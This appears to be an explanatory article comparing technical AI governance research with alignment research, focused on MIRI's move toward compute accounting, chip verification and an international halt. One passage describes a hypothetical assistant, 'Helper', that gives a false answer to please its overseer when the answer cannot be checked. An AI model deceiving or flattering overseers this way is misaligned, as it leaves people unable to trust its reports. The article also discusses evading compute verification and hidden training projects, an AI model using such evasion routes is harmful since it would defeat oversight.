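# Technical AI governance research as an alternative to alignment research when alignment is nearly impossible

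## The two kinds of research, and what "nearly impossible" means

Technical AI governance research is technical work that makes it possible to design, check and enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in the field measure the computing power that goes into AI systems, design controls for AI chips, and work out how rival states could check each other's compliance with a treaty. Some of them used to do alignment research, which is technical work to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. They changed fields because they came to think alignment was nearly impossible. The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which shifted its strategy from alignment to governance.

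Whether they chose well depends on whether one more researcher-year reduces risk more in governance than in alignment, given the work others already do, and on what the governance work had produced by late 2026. The comparison of marginal value depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

### Alignment research and its unknown difficulty

The standard example of an alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model answers a question in several ways, people mark the answers they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines RLHF as refining a model with human evaluations or preferences as the reward signal. Developers already use it on their most advanced models. Its weakness is that people can only reward what they can judge.

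The article *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates the weakness with an imaginary assistant named Helper. Training penalised Helper for false statements, so it tells the truth in ordinary use. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise or lower the budget deficit, a question that human experts cannot analyse. The true answer would go against the overseer's bias, and nobody can check the answer at the time, so Helper gives the false answer that would please the overseer.

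Better supervision might fix this, but it is an open question whether anything would fix it in systems far more capable than people. Chris Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, suggested treating the possible answers as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turned his suggestion into a scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation. At level 2, diligent RLHF is enough. At level 4, RLHF fails as it did with Helper, and people need "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising work they could not check unaided. At level 9, nobody can align a system built by deep learning, the present method of training large neural networks, and researchers would have to start again with a different method. At level 10, aligning a superintelligent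 system is impossible in principle.

The scale ranks its levels without specifying the distances between them. The ranking is one author's attempt, offered for correction, and the author's rough impression is that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are large. The scale is more useful for showing what people disagree about than as a measurement.

Experiments on today's systems can't settle how hard alignment is, because at level 8 and above, techniques that work on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones. Good results today therefore look much the same whether alignment is easy or hard. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* also argues that the effort required rises with the level, so that making the same amount of progress and checking that it is real both take far more work at level 7 than at level 3. If that is right, a year of alignment research achieves less in a hard world, even where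 success remains possible.

An alignment technique that is not good enough could do harm by making a system look well behaved, and so easier to sell and trust. *Ten Levels* raises this worry but partly withdraws it, because nobody knows which techniques are good enough. Someone who thinks the difficulty is probably at the low levels should keep improving present methods, but someone who thinks it is probably at levels 8 to 10 has reason to work on something else, which could be a more ambitious kind of alignment research.

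### Two readings of a hard world

A "hard world" is a scenario in which aligning very capable AI is impossible, or impossible in the time available. These two cases have quite different consequences, and arguments for leaving alignment research often conflate them.

Suppose first that alignment is impossible in principle. A temporary delay then only postpones the harm. The extra years are worth having, and governments could use them to make the restrictions permanent, but in the long run only a lasting halt helps. Alignment research cannot succeed in this case, but it can still supply evidence. For the pessimistic case, *Ten Levels* recommends rigorous testing of the most advanced systems and interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) to show that the pessimists are right and build the will to stop.

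Now suppose that alignment is possible but slow. To use invented numbers, say it needs twenty more years of work and dangerous systems will arrive in eight, which leaves a gap of twelve years. A treaty that delays those systems by seven years would not be enough alone, and neither would a breakthrough that saves alignment researchers five years, but together they would close the gap. Economists call two such things complements because more of one raises the value of the other.

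With the same numbers, however, if a treaty already provides the full twelve years, the breakthrough adds nothing to safety. The two are then substitutes, so more of one lowers the value of the other. Alignment and governance work are complements as long as neither is enough alone, which seems the more likely situation in a hard world of the slow kind. In either case, they compete for the same technically trained people.

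Delay carries its own risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this risk in an economic model of an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and paying customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the world at each level for longer, and the model counts a risk for every month spent there. The baseline scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Early safety research with computing power taken from customers lowers that to 51 percent. The best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

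That is a reason not to assume that delay always adds much. I would not apply it to a hard world, though, because the model caps the delay at twelve months and assumes that safety research reliably lowers the risk.

The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains that a regulator who wants to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for ending the delay needs a lower bound on how productive safety research is. Anyone who thinks alignment may be nearly impossible cannot supply that bound, and so cannot say in advance when the delay would end.

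### What technical AI governance research covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can identify where rules are needed, inform the choice between them, and improve the options by providing ways to enforce or comply with them. Unlike alignment research, it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer.

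Their definition is broad. It takes in watermarks for AI-generated content, audits of models and checks on training data. People who treat governance as an alternative to alignment mostly work on narrower ground, in three strands:

- Compute accounting is the counting of chips and of the operations they perform, so that officials can apply a limit stated in computing power.
- Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into or attached to an AI chip that report on its use or restrict it.
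- Treaty verification is the study of how one party to an agreement could check what another does with its chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally) and later a coordinated halt. Much of this research shares that aim, though the tools would also support milder rules, such as reporting duties.

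Reuel and colleagues describe many of the governance tools they list as hypothetical, and warn that hardware built to monitor large AI projects could also be used to spy on individuals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that studies of verification could show people how to evade it. So governance research, like alignment research, can do more harm than good.

### Why the work centres on compute

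"Compute" means the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Training produces a model from data, and inference uses the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Both run on AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines these chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations and leaves the exact wording to an annex.

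An AI developer also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy those in seconds and hide them on a disk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for governing compute instead, also found in earlier work such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Outsiders can detect compute because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. Governments can withhold it because chips are physical goods. Anyone with access to the records can count it.

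Withholding is easier because so few firms make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years for a run of that size, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. A limit at that level would therefore affect large clusters of chips but not ordinary computers.

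The case for compute weakens as the limit is lowered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Ownership doesn't show which building the chips are in, and the large facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue house only 15 percent of the total. Satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-type chips, but may miss smaller ones.

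Koopmanschap and Barten think the compute needed for a dangerous system may fall over time, in which case smaller sites would begin to matter. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, and controls on newly made chips and monitored data centres to hold up fairly well. A ten-year delay has to be enforced through only ten years of that decline, but a permanent halt has to be enforced however far the compute requirement falls, so enforcement is hardest in the world where alignment research is most hopeless.

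Checking an agreement involves two parties, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calls the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover owns the monitored hardware and claims to comply, and the Verifier checks that claim. The Verifier fears that the Prover is running undeclared work, while the Prover fears that the Verifier's equipment will steal its commercial or military secrets. A verification device must satisfy both parties to be useful for a treaty between rivals.

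### How far a piece of work has got

Experts disagree widely about whether such devices can work. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates for hardware-enabled verification between states run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. With opinions that far apart, it helps to look at what people have built and who has tried to break it. Five delivery stages mark the difference:

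1. Paper: somebody has published a design or an analysis.
2. Prototype: somebody has built a version that runs.
3. Independent adversarial test: people outside the team have tried to cheat it or break it, and have reported what happened.
4. Deployment: operators use it on working AI hardware.
5. Use in a law or agreement: a rule in force relies on it.

Ansari grades twenty hardware mechanisms on a similar scale, from speculative to currently deployable, and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. The scale measures engineering readiness and has no separate stage for hostile testing, which matters a great deal for treaties. For example, software that tells AI training apart from other computing has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari rates it deployable where the operator cooperates, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an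 operator who disguises the work. It is therefore still at the prototype stage for a treaty between rivals.

Work can also skip stages. The AI Act's threshold is in law, but Ansari points out that it relies on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Reaching a late stage is therefore weak evidence that a method would withstand cheating. An early stage also doesn't show that another researcher would be wasted there. A design may be stuck on paper because it lacks engineers, in which case one more would help a lot. If it is stuck because no government wants it, another engineer may change very little.

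## MIRI's move from alignment research to technical governance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act. Its *Research* page still lists some of the results. "Corrigibility" is about AI systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them or switch them off. It analyses utility functions (rules that score outcomes) meant to make an agent shut down when someone presses a button. The agent should have no reason to block the button or to cause someone to press it, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any system it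 builds. "Logical Induction" gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements nobody has yet proved.

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy line of alignment research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years on smaller projects and looking for a better plan. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

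MIRI's alignment research was not going well, and the institute scaled it back before it had a governance programme to replace it.

### The change of objectives

In 2023 MIRI adopted three objectives, which it announced early in 2024. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The communications objective was to explain the danger to a wide audience. Research came third and still included some alignment work. According to MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* job advertisement, the shift happened in the summer of 2023.

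MIRI gave two reasons for the move. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low base. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was widely read, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a public statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

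One staff member dissented on record, saying they thought MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research and that it should turn to technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. Lisa Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024, and its work is closer to the dissenter's proposal than to the main plan. The team has remained smaller than the communications team, which had about seven full-time staff in late 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. In May 2026, MIRI listed three technical governance researchers, with Thiergart as a former lead.

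The three come from varied backgrounds:

- Aaron Scher has a degree in psychology. He did independent alignment research in 2023 through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and later managed teams that studied interpretability and sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear). He joined in July 2024.
- Peter Barnett has a master's degree in physics and worked on reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to do technical alignment.
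- David Abecassis was the lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics, and studied competition between the United States and China before he joined.

Of these, only Barnett had done alignment research at MIRI. The institute changed direction largely by hiring rather than by retraining its alignment researchers. Alignment research still lost people, including Thiergart, who had helped pioneer activation steering, a method that changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs.

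### What the team has produced

MIRI's Technical Governance Team began by commenting on US policy. Its web page lists a response to a proposal to make developers report on advanced models and large computing clusters, and comments on guidance about misuse. The team's paper on AI evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities, concluded that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't establish the upper limit of what it can do. If that is right, a regulator cannot rely on tests to certify that a model is safe, which strengthens the case for limiting inputs such as compute.

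The larger works came next: the research agenda by Barnett and Scher in 2025, a draft international agreement that November, a paper on verifying restrictions on research, and a design for a verification system. In 2026 the team's topics became more specific. MIRI lists posts between April and September on how a country might secretly train a model across scattered sites, and on whether growing use of compute after training undermines thresholds based on training compute. Other posts deal with hardware, covering side channels (information leaks through things like timing or power use), trusted execution environments (areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read), and limits on the connections between chips that would show the chips are not training a model.

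Junior researchers did some of this work. Two of the 2026 posts came from a fellowship the team ran, and one came from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentoring programme.

Nearly all of the team's work still exists only as papers, and its influence is hard to judge. The team joined working groups on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act in 2024 and 2025, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board invited Scher to speak on verification in late 2025. MIRI reported while fundraising that people in governments and think tanks have found the team's work useful, but no law or agreement is based on it so far.

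### Four ways governments might respond

The 2025 agenda is where the team explains why it works on a halt at all. It describes four scenarios for how governments respond to advanced AI, and MIRI rates the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
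| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means a bad arrangement of power or values that becomes permanent.

The team prefers Off Switch and Halt, in which AI development would halt until the field could justify continuing. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The team thinks this invites war and would leave the alignment problem unsolved, with less time to solve it. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI with little government control. The team expects it to collapse as AI becomes important to armies and economies, and doubts that investment in defence could keep up with threats such as engineered pathogens.

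In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, as in nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because its rivals would interfere with any project that went too far. This can keep progress slow with little cooperation, but only if countries can see and disrupt each other's projects. Detecting and disrupting projects is easier while advanced training takes many thousands of chips, though the team notes that this could change.

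The ratings are the team's own judgement. They compare the scenarios as if each had come about, so the low figures in the top row are for a halt that works. The team lists "difficult to implement" among that scenario's drawbacks, but the risk ratings do not account for this difficulty. Somebody who thought a halt had a one-in-fifty chance of succeeding might still prefer to work on making Light-Touch somewhat safer. The table supports the claim that a halt would be the best outcome, but not that working towards one is the best use of a researcher's time.

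### The argument, step by step

MIRI makes its case across several documents. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Alignment is far from solved.
2. Little time is left before somebody builds dangerous systems.
3. Only an international halt would give enough time.
4. A halt needs verification.
5. Verification needs technical people.

From these it would follow that technically skilled people should work on verification.

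Few researchers would claim that anyone knows how to align a system much more capable than people, but they disagree about how far away a solution is. MIRI's pessimism rests partly on its own slow progress on agent foundations, which is better evidence about agent foundations than about the methods other groups use. MIRI replies that most of the field works on problems that avoid the central difficulty, though most researchers in the field disagree.

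Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has moved in the opposite direction to MIRI on how hard alignment is. He used to think that solving misalignment would take deep new insights, but later came to think that about forty measures, none very hard, would remove much of the problem. He may have meant systems near human level and not superintelligence. He also became much more doubtful that AI companies would have the time or willingness to adopt the measures. That doubt is an argument for some kind of enforcement, and so for governance work, even if alignment is fairly easy.

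On the second premise, an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6 years until artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas). Short timelines matter only relative to the work left to do, which could take decades according to the agenda. MIRI therefore claims that alignment will not succeed in time. If alignment were impossible in principle, the third premise would have to be different.

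That third premise is the hardest to establish. The team reaches it by eliminating three broad scenarios, but this does not rule out mixtures of them. For example, two governments might restrict only the very largest training runs and gain a few years. Even a thirty-year halt would leave alignment no further along if every capable researcher spent it on enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time to enhance human intelligence and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result. But that replaces one unsolved technical problem with another, and it may take longer than any halt would last.

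The fourth premise is the strongest. Governments that fear losing a race are unlikely to stop just because a rival promises to. It is less clear how much verification they need, because that depends on how strict the halt is. Satellites can already find most very large data centers, so a modest agreement on large training runs could start with existing methods. MIRI wants a much stricter halt, which would require verification methods that nobody has built yet.

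According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* page, written for people choosing careers, technical governance research needs many of the same skills as AI safety research. This is true but vague. It fits compute accounting and the study of how training could evade a limit, but it fits sealed processors and side channels less well because they are hardware security subjects. If verification is short of chip designers and security engineers, an alignment researcher who moves into it would first have a lot to learn, and funders might do better to hire the engineers directly.

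Even if all five premises are true, the need to verify a halt doesn't show that research on verification is what is missing. Political will might be missing instead. MIRI seems to think so, since it put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023 and has since assigned about twice as many staff to communications as to research. Even according to the agenda, there may be no consensus that a halt is needed.

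One of two decent replies is that political will could emerge suddenly after a frightening accident, while verification hardware would take years even on the most optimistic estimate the UN board reported. The agenda therefore calls for building the Off Switch before anyone decides to use it.

The other reply is that workable verification might help to create the political will for a halt. A minister who believes that nobody could enforce a halt has little reason to pursue one. *Building technology to drive AI governance* makes a related case to technically skilled people choosing between alignment research and policy. It recommends building oversight tools, arguing that cheap methods of checking could make strict oversight normal and ease the conflict between openness and commercial secrecy. The argument is much weaker for rival states, because a country in an arms race has more reason to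 cheat than a company that accepts oversight.

Both replies are stronger reasons to build and test equipment than to do more analysis, which is most of what MIRI's team has produced. Some analysis has to come first because engineers need to know what to build, and three researchers with no hardware laboratory are probably right to start with it. But the longer verification work is limited to analysis, the weaker the lead-time argument for it becomes.

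### Do people drift to whatever looks solvable?

*The Field of AI Alignment* compares AI safety to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. It proposes a mechanism for how a whole field could end up in this position. In its example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field together. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. After some months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no headway, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on an easier problem, gets small but visible results, and stays. Funders can see Bob's results but not whether they matter, so over time the field fills with people who, like Bob, work on easier problems.

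The essay criticizes easy alignment research, and Alice, who moves to governance, is the one who judged the difficulty correctly. People who cite the essay against MIRI's move need the additional claim that the same mechanism operates in governance research. This may be true. A technical governance researcher can reliably finish a survey of side channels or a draft treaty clause, and a funder can count these, but whether they make a halt more likely is as hard to see as the value of Bob's results.

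Verification researchers may drift towards easy versions of their problem. The best reply to this concern is that others can catch them by having hostile engineers try to cheat the monitoring devices they build. Most alignment research lacks such a test, because nobody can yet run the equivalent on a superintelligence. This reply depends on the tests taking place, and it doesn't apply to papers about devices or to the question of whether any state would sign an agreement.

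The essay also describes people who reach the hard part of a problem, see no way to make progress, turn back by reflex, and then find a justification. No doubt this happens. But the essay holds that such people can always find another justification, so any defence counts as further proof against them. An objection that can't be answered can't help anyone decide between the two fields.

Its own remedy is more alignment research of an ambitious kind, done by new recruits with about the technical ability of a physics postdoc and kept somewhat apart from the existing field. Its evidence is the writer's experience that such people see how to start on the core problems. If that is right, the field would be wrong to follow Alice out of alignment research, though she may have been right to leave. Her lack of progress reflects her own abilities and is only indirect evidence of what a better-prepared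 person could do.

A harsher version of the objection appeared in about June 2022, in a comment on the announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, an academic group in Prague. The commenter was evidently Yudkowsky, since people who replied called him Eliezer and discussed his well-known phrase about dying with dignity. He wrote that nobody had a plan for the technical problem, so people turned to problems that looked less unsolvable, including writing AI governance papers that politicians would ignore. He softened this in a follow-up, saying that he did not object to people in governance who admitted how hard the technical problem was, but he thought their work could not succeed without a technical solution that nobody had.

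Within about a year his own institute had made governance its priority. In 2022 he thought that anyone hoping to bring the major governments on board was ignorant of politics or merely moralising. The public reaction of 2023 was evidence against that, so MIRI can fairly say that it changed its mind when the facts changed. But these political changes made persuasion look more promising without making a monitoring device any easier to build, so they justify MIRI's communications work better than its technical governance research.

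His other point is still a valid objection to a temporary halt that ends with alignment unsolved. Supporters of the move must therefore hope that the halt becomes permanent, that people find another route such as enhancing human intelligence, or that someone continues alignment research in the meantime.

Readers of the 2024 announcement raised a more practical worry, that MIRI would gain little political influence while persuading talented people to give up technical research. If alignment is hard, the loss would be small because those people would mostly have failed anyway. If it is easier, the field could lose some researchers who would have succeeded had MIRI's pessimism not discouraged them.

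### How many people and how much money have followed

No one has published a count of people who have moved from alignment research to technical governance. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 45 organisations and 500 people on the non-technical side of AI safety. His total includes policy and advocacy as well as research, and he gives no separate figure for compute accounting, chip mechanisms or treaty verification.

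MIRI's entry-level fellowship is a slow way to add researchers to a field that is supposedly short of them. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, planned it for early 2026 and offered eight weeks of full-time, mostly remote work at $1,200 a week, or $9,600 per fellow. MIRI's *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research*, from September 2026, places the programme in the summer and says it was meant partly to expand the team. It gives no number of fellows or hires, and says that MIRI has no plans for another round in the near future.

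Academic interest is wider but less focused. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest academic meetings on AI, hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in July 2025. The workshop used the term in its broad sense, so attendance would not show how many people work on enforcing limits.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 across all its activities, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. At the end of 2025, it was seeking $6 million from donors, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of these figures separates technical governance from communications, but the governance share is probably smaller, given three researchers and seven communications staff. There is also no published total for what funders across the field spend on technical governance research.

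## Compute accounting: thresholds in law and the counting of training runs

Compute accounting is the one strand of technical AI governance that is already in law. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so several governments have attached duties to any training run that exceeds a set number of operations. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but uses it because it reflects model size and the amount of training data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve chips in advance, so they know the rough figure before training starts.

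None of the laws described here forbids a large training run. Their compute thresholds only determine who has to report, test and take precautions. Caps that would stop a run exist only in proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the Commission's guidelines describe two. One counts the hardware:

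training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

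The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The run in the example could train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. An inspector with both sets of figures could check one against the other.

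The shortcut works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the model's compute by a factor of about 23.

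At 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example training run is six times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶. The same chips would pass the EU threshold after about two weeks and the Californian one after nearly five months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 figure is right, that model used too little compute to bring its developer under the Californian law, although a larger model from the same company would.

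### What belongs in the total

The multiplication is easy. The hard part is deciding which operations belong to which model.

The Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. That includes pretraining (the long first phase of training on a large amount of data), later fine-tuning, and the production of private synthetic data (training examples generated by another model). A developer who generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. All operations count equally, regardless of their numerical precision.

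Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith after using slightly more than 10²⁵. This error is small compared with some others in this field, but it would cause disputes if training above the threshold were banned.

There is a larger gap for companies that build on somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, a third is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could add almost twice the EU's threshold in further training without becoming responsible for the model. The rule is meant to spare the thousands of firms that make small changes, which is sensible, but it also exempts very large training runs when the original model used a very large amount of compute.

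### The thresholds and what has happened to them

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which was still in the legal text as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

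A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These extra duties lapse if the developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced and the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

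The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, concerned the accuracy of compute figures.

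The threshold is already out of date. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary, but gives no formula or timetable. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months.

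The United States had a reporting threshold for fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to describe their security and risk management. Cloud companies also had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast enough connections. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still set a useful precedent by showing that a government can run such a scheme, although nobody learned whether the reports would have been accurate if a company had wanted to cheat.

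California's SB 53 now uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman, developers above it must publish information and report incidents, and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million. That is a small sum for a company that can afford a training run that large, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on the fines. New York's RAISE Act, which also targets developers of the largest models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

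### Who checks the figures

In practice, the EU relies on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found the same in the American and British approaches. None of the three can independently confirm that a developer has declared all its training runs.

Checking a compute figure with the hardware formula would require evidence for each term. The manufacturer's data sheet gives peak speed, and sales records or a visit to the building would show the number of chips. A cloud company's billing records already list how many chips each customer used and for how long. At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, so a cloud company could alert the regulator when a customer had used, say, half of that. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind, which would not require the company to look at its customers' code or data. It would work only if cloud companies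 also confirmed who their customers were and shared the information, because a customer could otherwise divide the work between several companies. It would not work for developers that own their data centres.

Electricity use gives a rougher check. At about a kilowatt per chip, the 20,000 chips in the example would use about 43 million kilowatt-hours in ninety days. The EU already requires developers to document the compute and energy that went into a model, so the AI Office could compare the two, although both figures come from the developer. The office also couldn't tell from power use whether the chips were training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

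Utilisation and which model the work was for are the hardest things to check from outside. A regulator would need the developer's training logs, counters on the chips, or a way to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Logs and an auditor with legal powers might be enough for a government dealing with companies on its own territory, but rival states have no such powers over each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods, partly by this difficulty, into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on special rules for hardware.

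Self-reporting may be good enough for the present laws. A company that trains one of the world's largest models usually wants people to know, and its legal duties are modest compared with the cost of the run. A cap on training compute would be different because the project's value would depend on staying below the limit or appearing to.

### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly accurate count measures only the compute used to train a model. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year.

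Estimates of how fast this happens differ greatly. An older, widely used estimate from Epoch AI is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a post in December 2025 titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

A threefold annual gain in efficiency compounds to 27-fold over three years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ today. To hold capability at its present level, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²³, which would be awkward but manageable. A sixtyfold annual gain compounds to 216,000-fold, and the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. No inspectorate could enforce that cap, because a single H100 could perform that much computation in a day and a half.

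Sixtyfold gains seem unlikely to last for three years. The two figures also measure different things. Epoch AI's is based on how well models predict text, while MIRI's concerns "catch-up" progress, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs, so some of the gain depends on there being a leader, and catch-up progress might slow under a halt that stopped the leaders. But the lower figure could still be too low for setting a cap, since catching up is what a government would fear from a hidden project. If the true figure is even tenfold a year, a cap would need to fall a thousandfold in three years.

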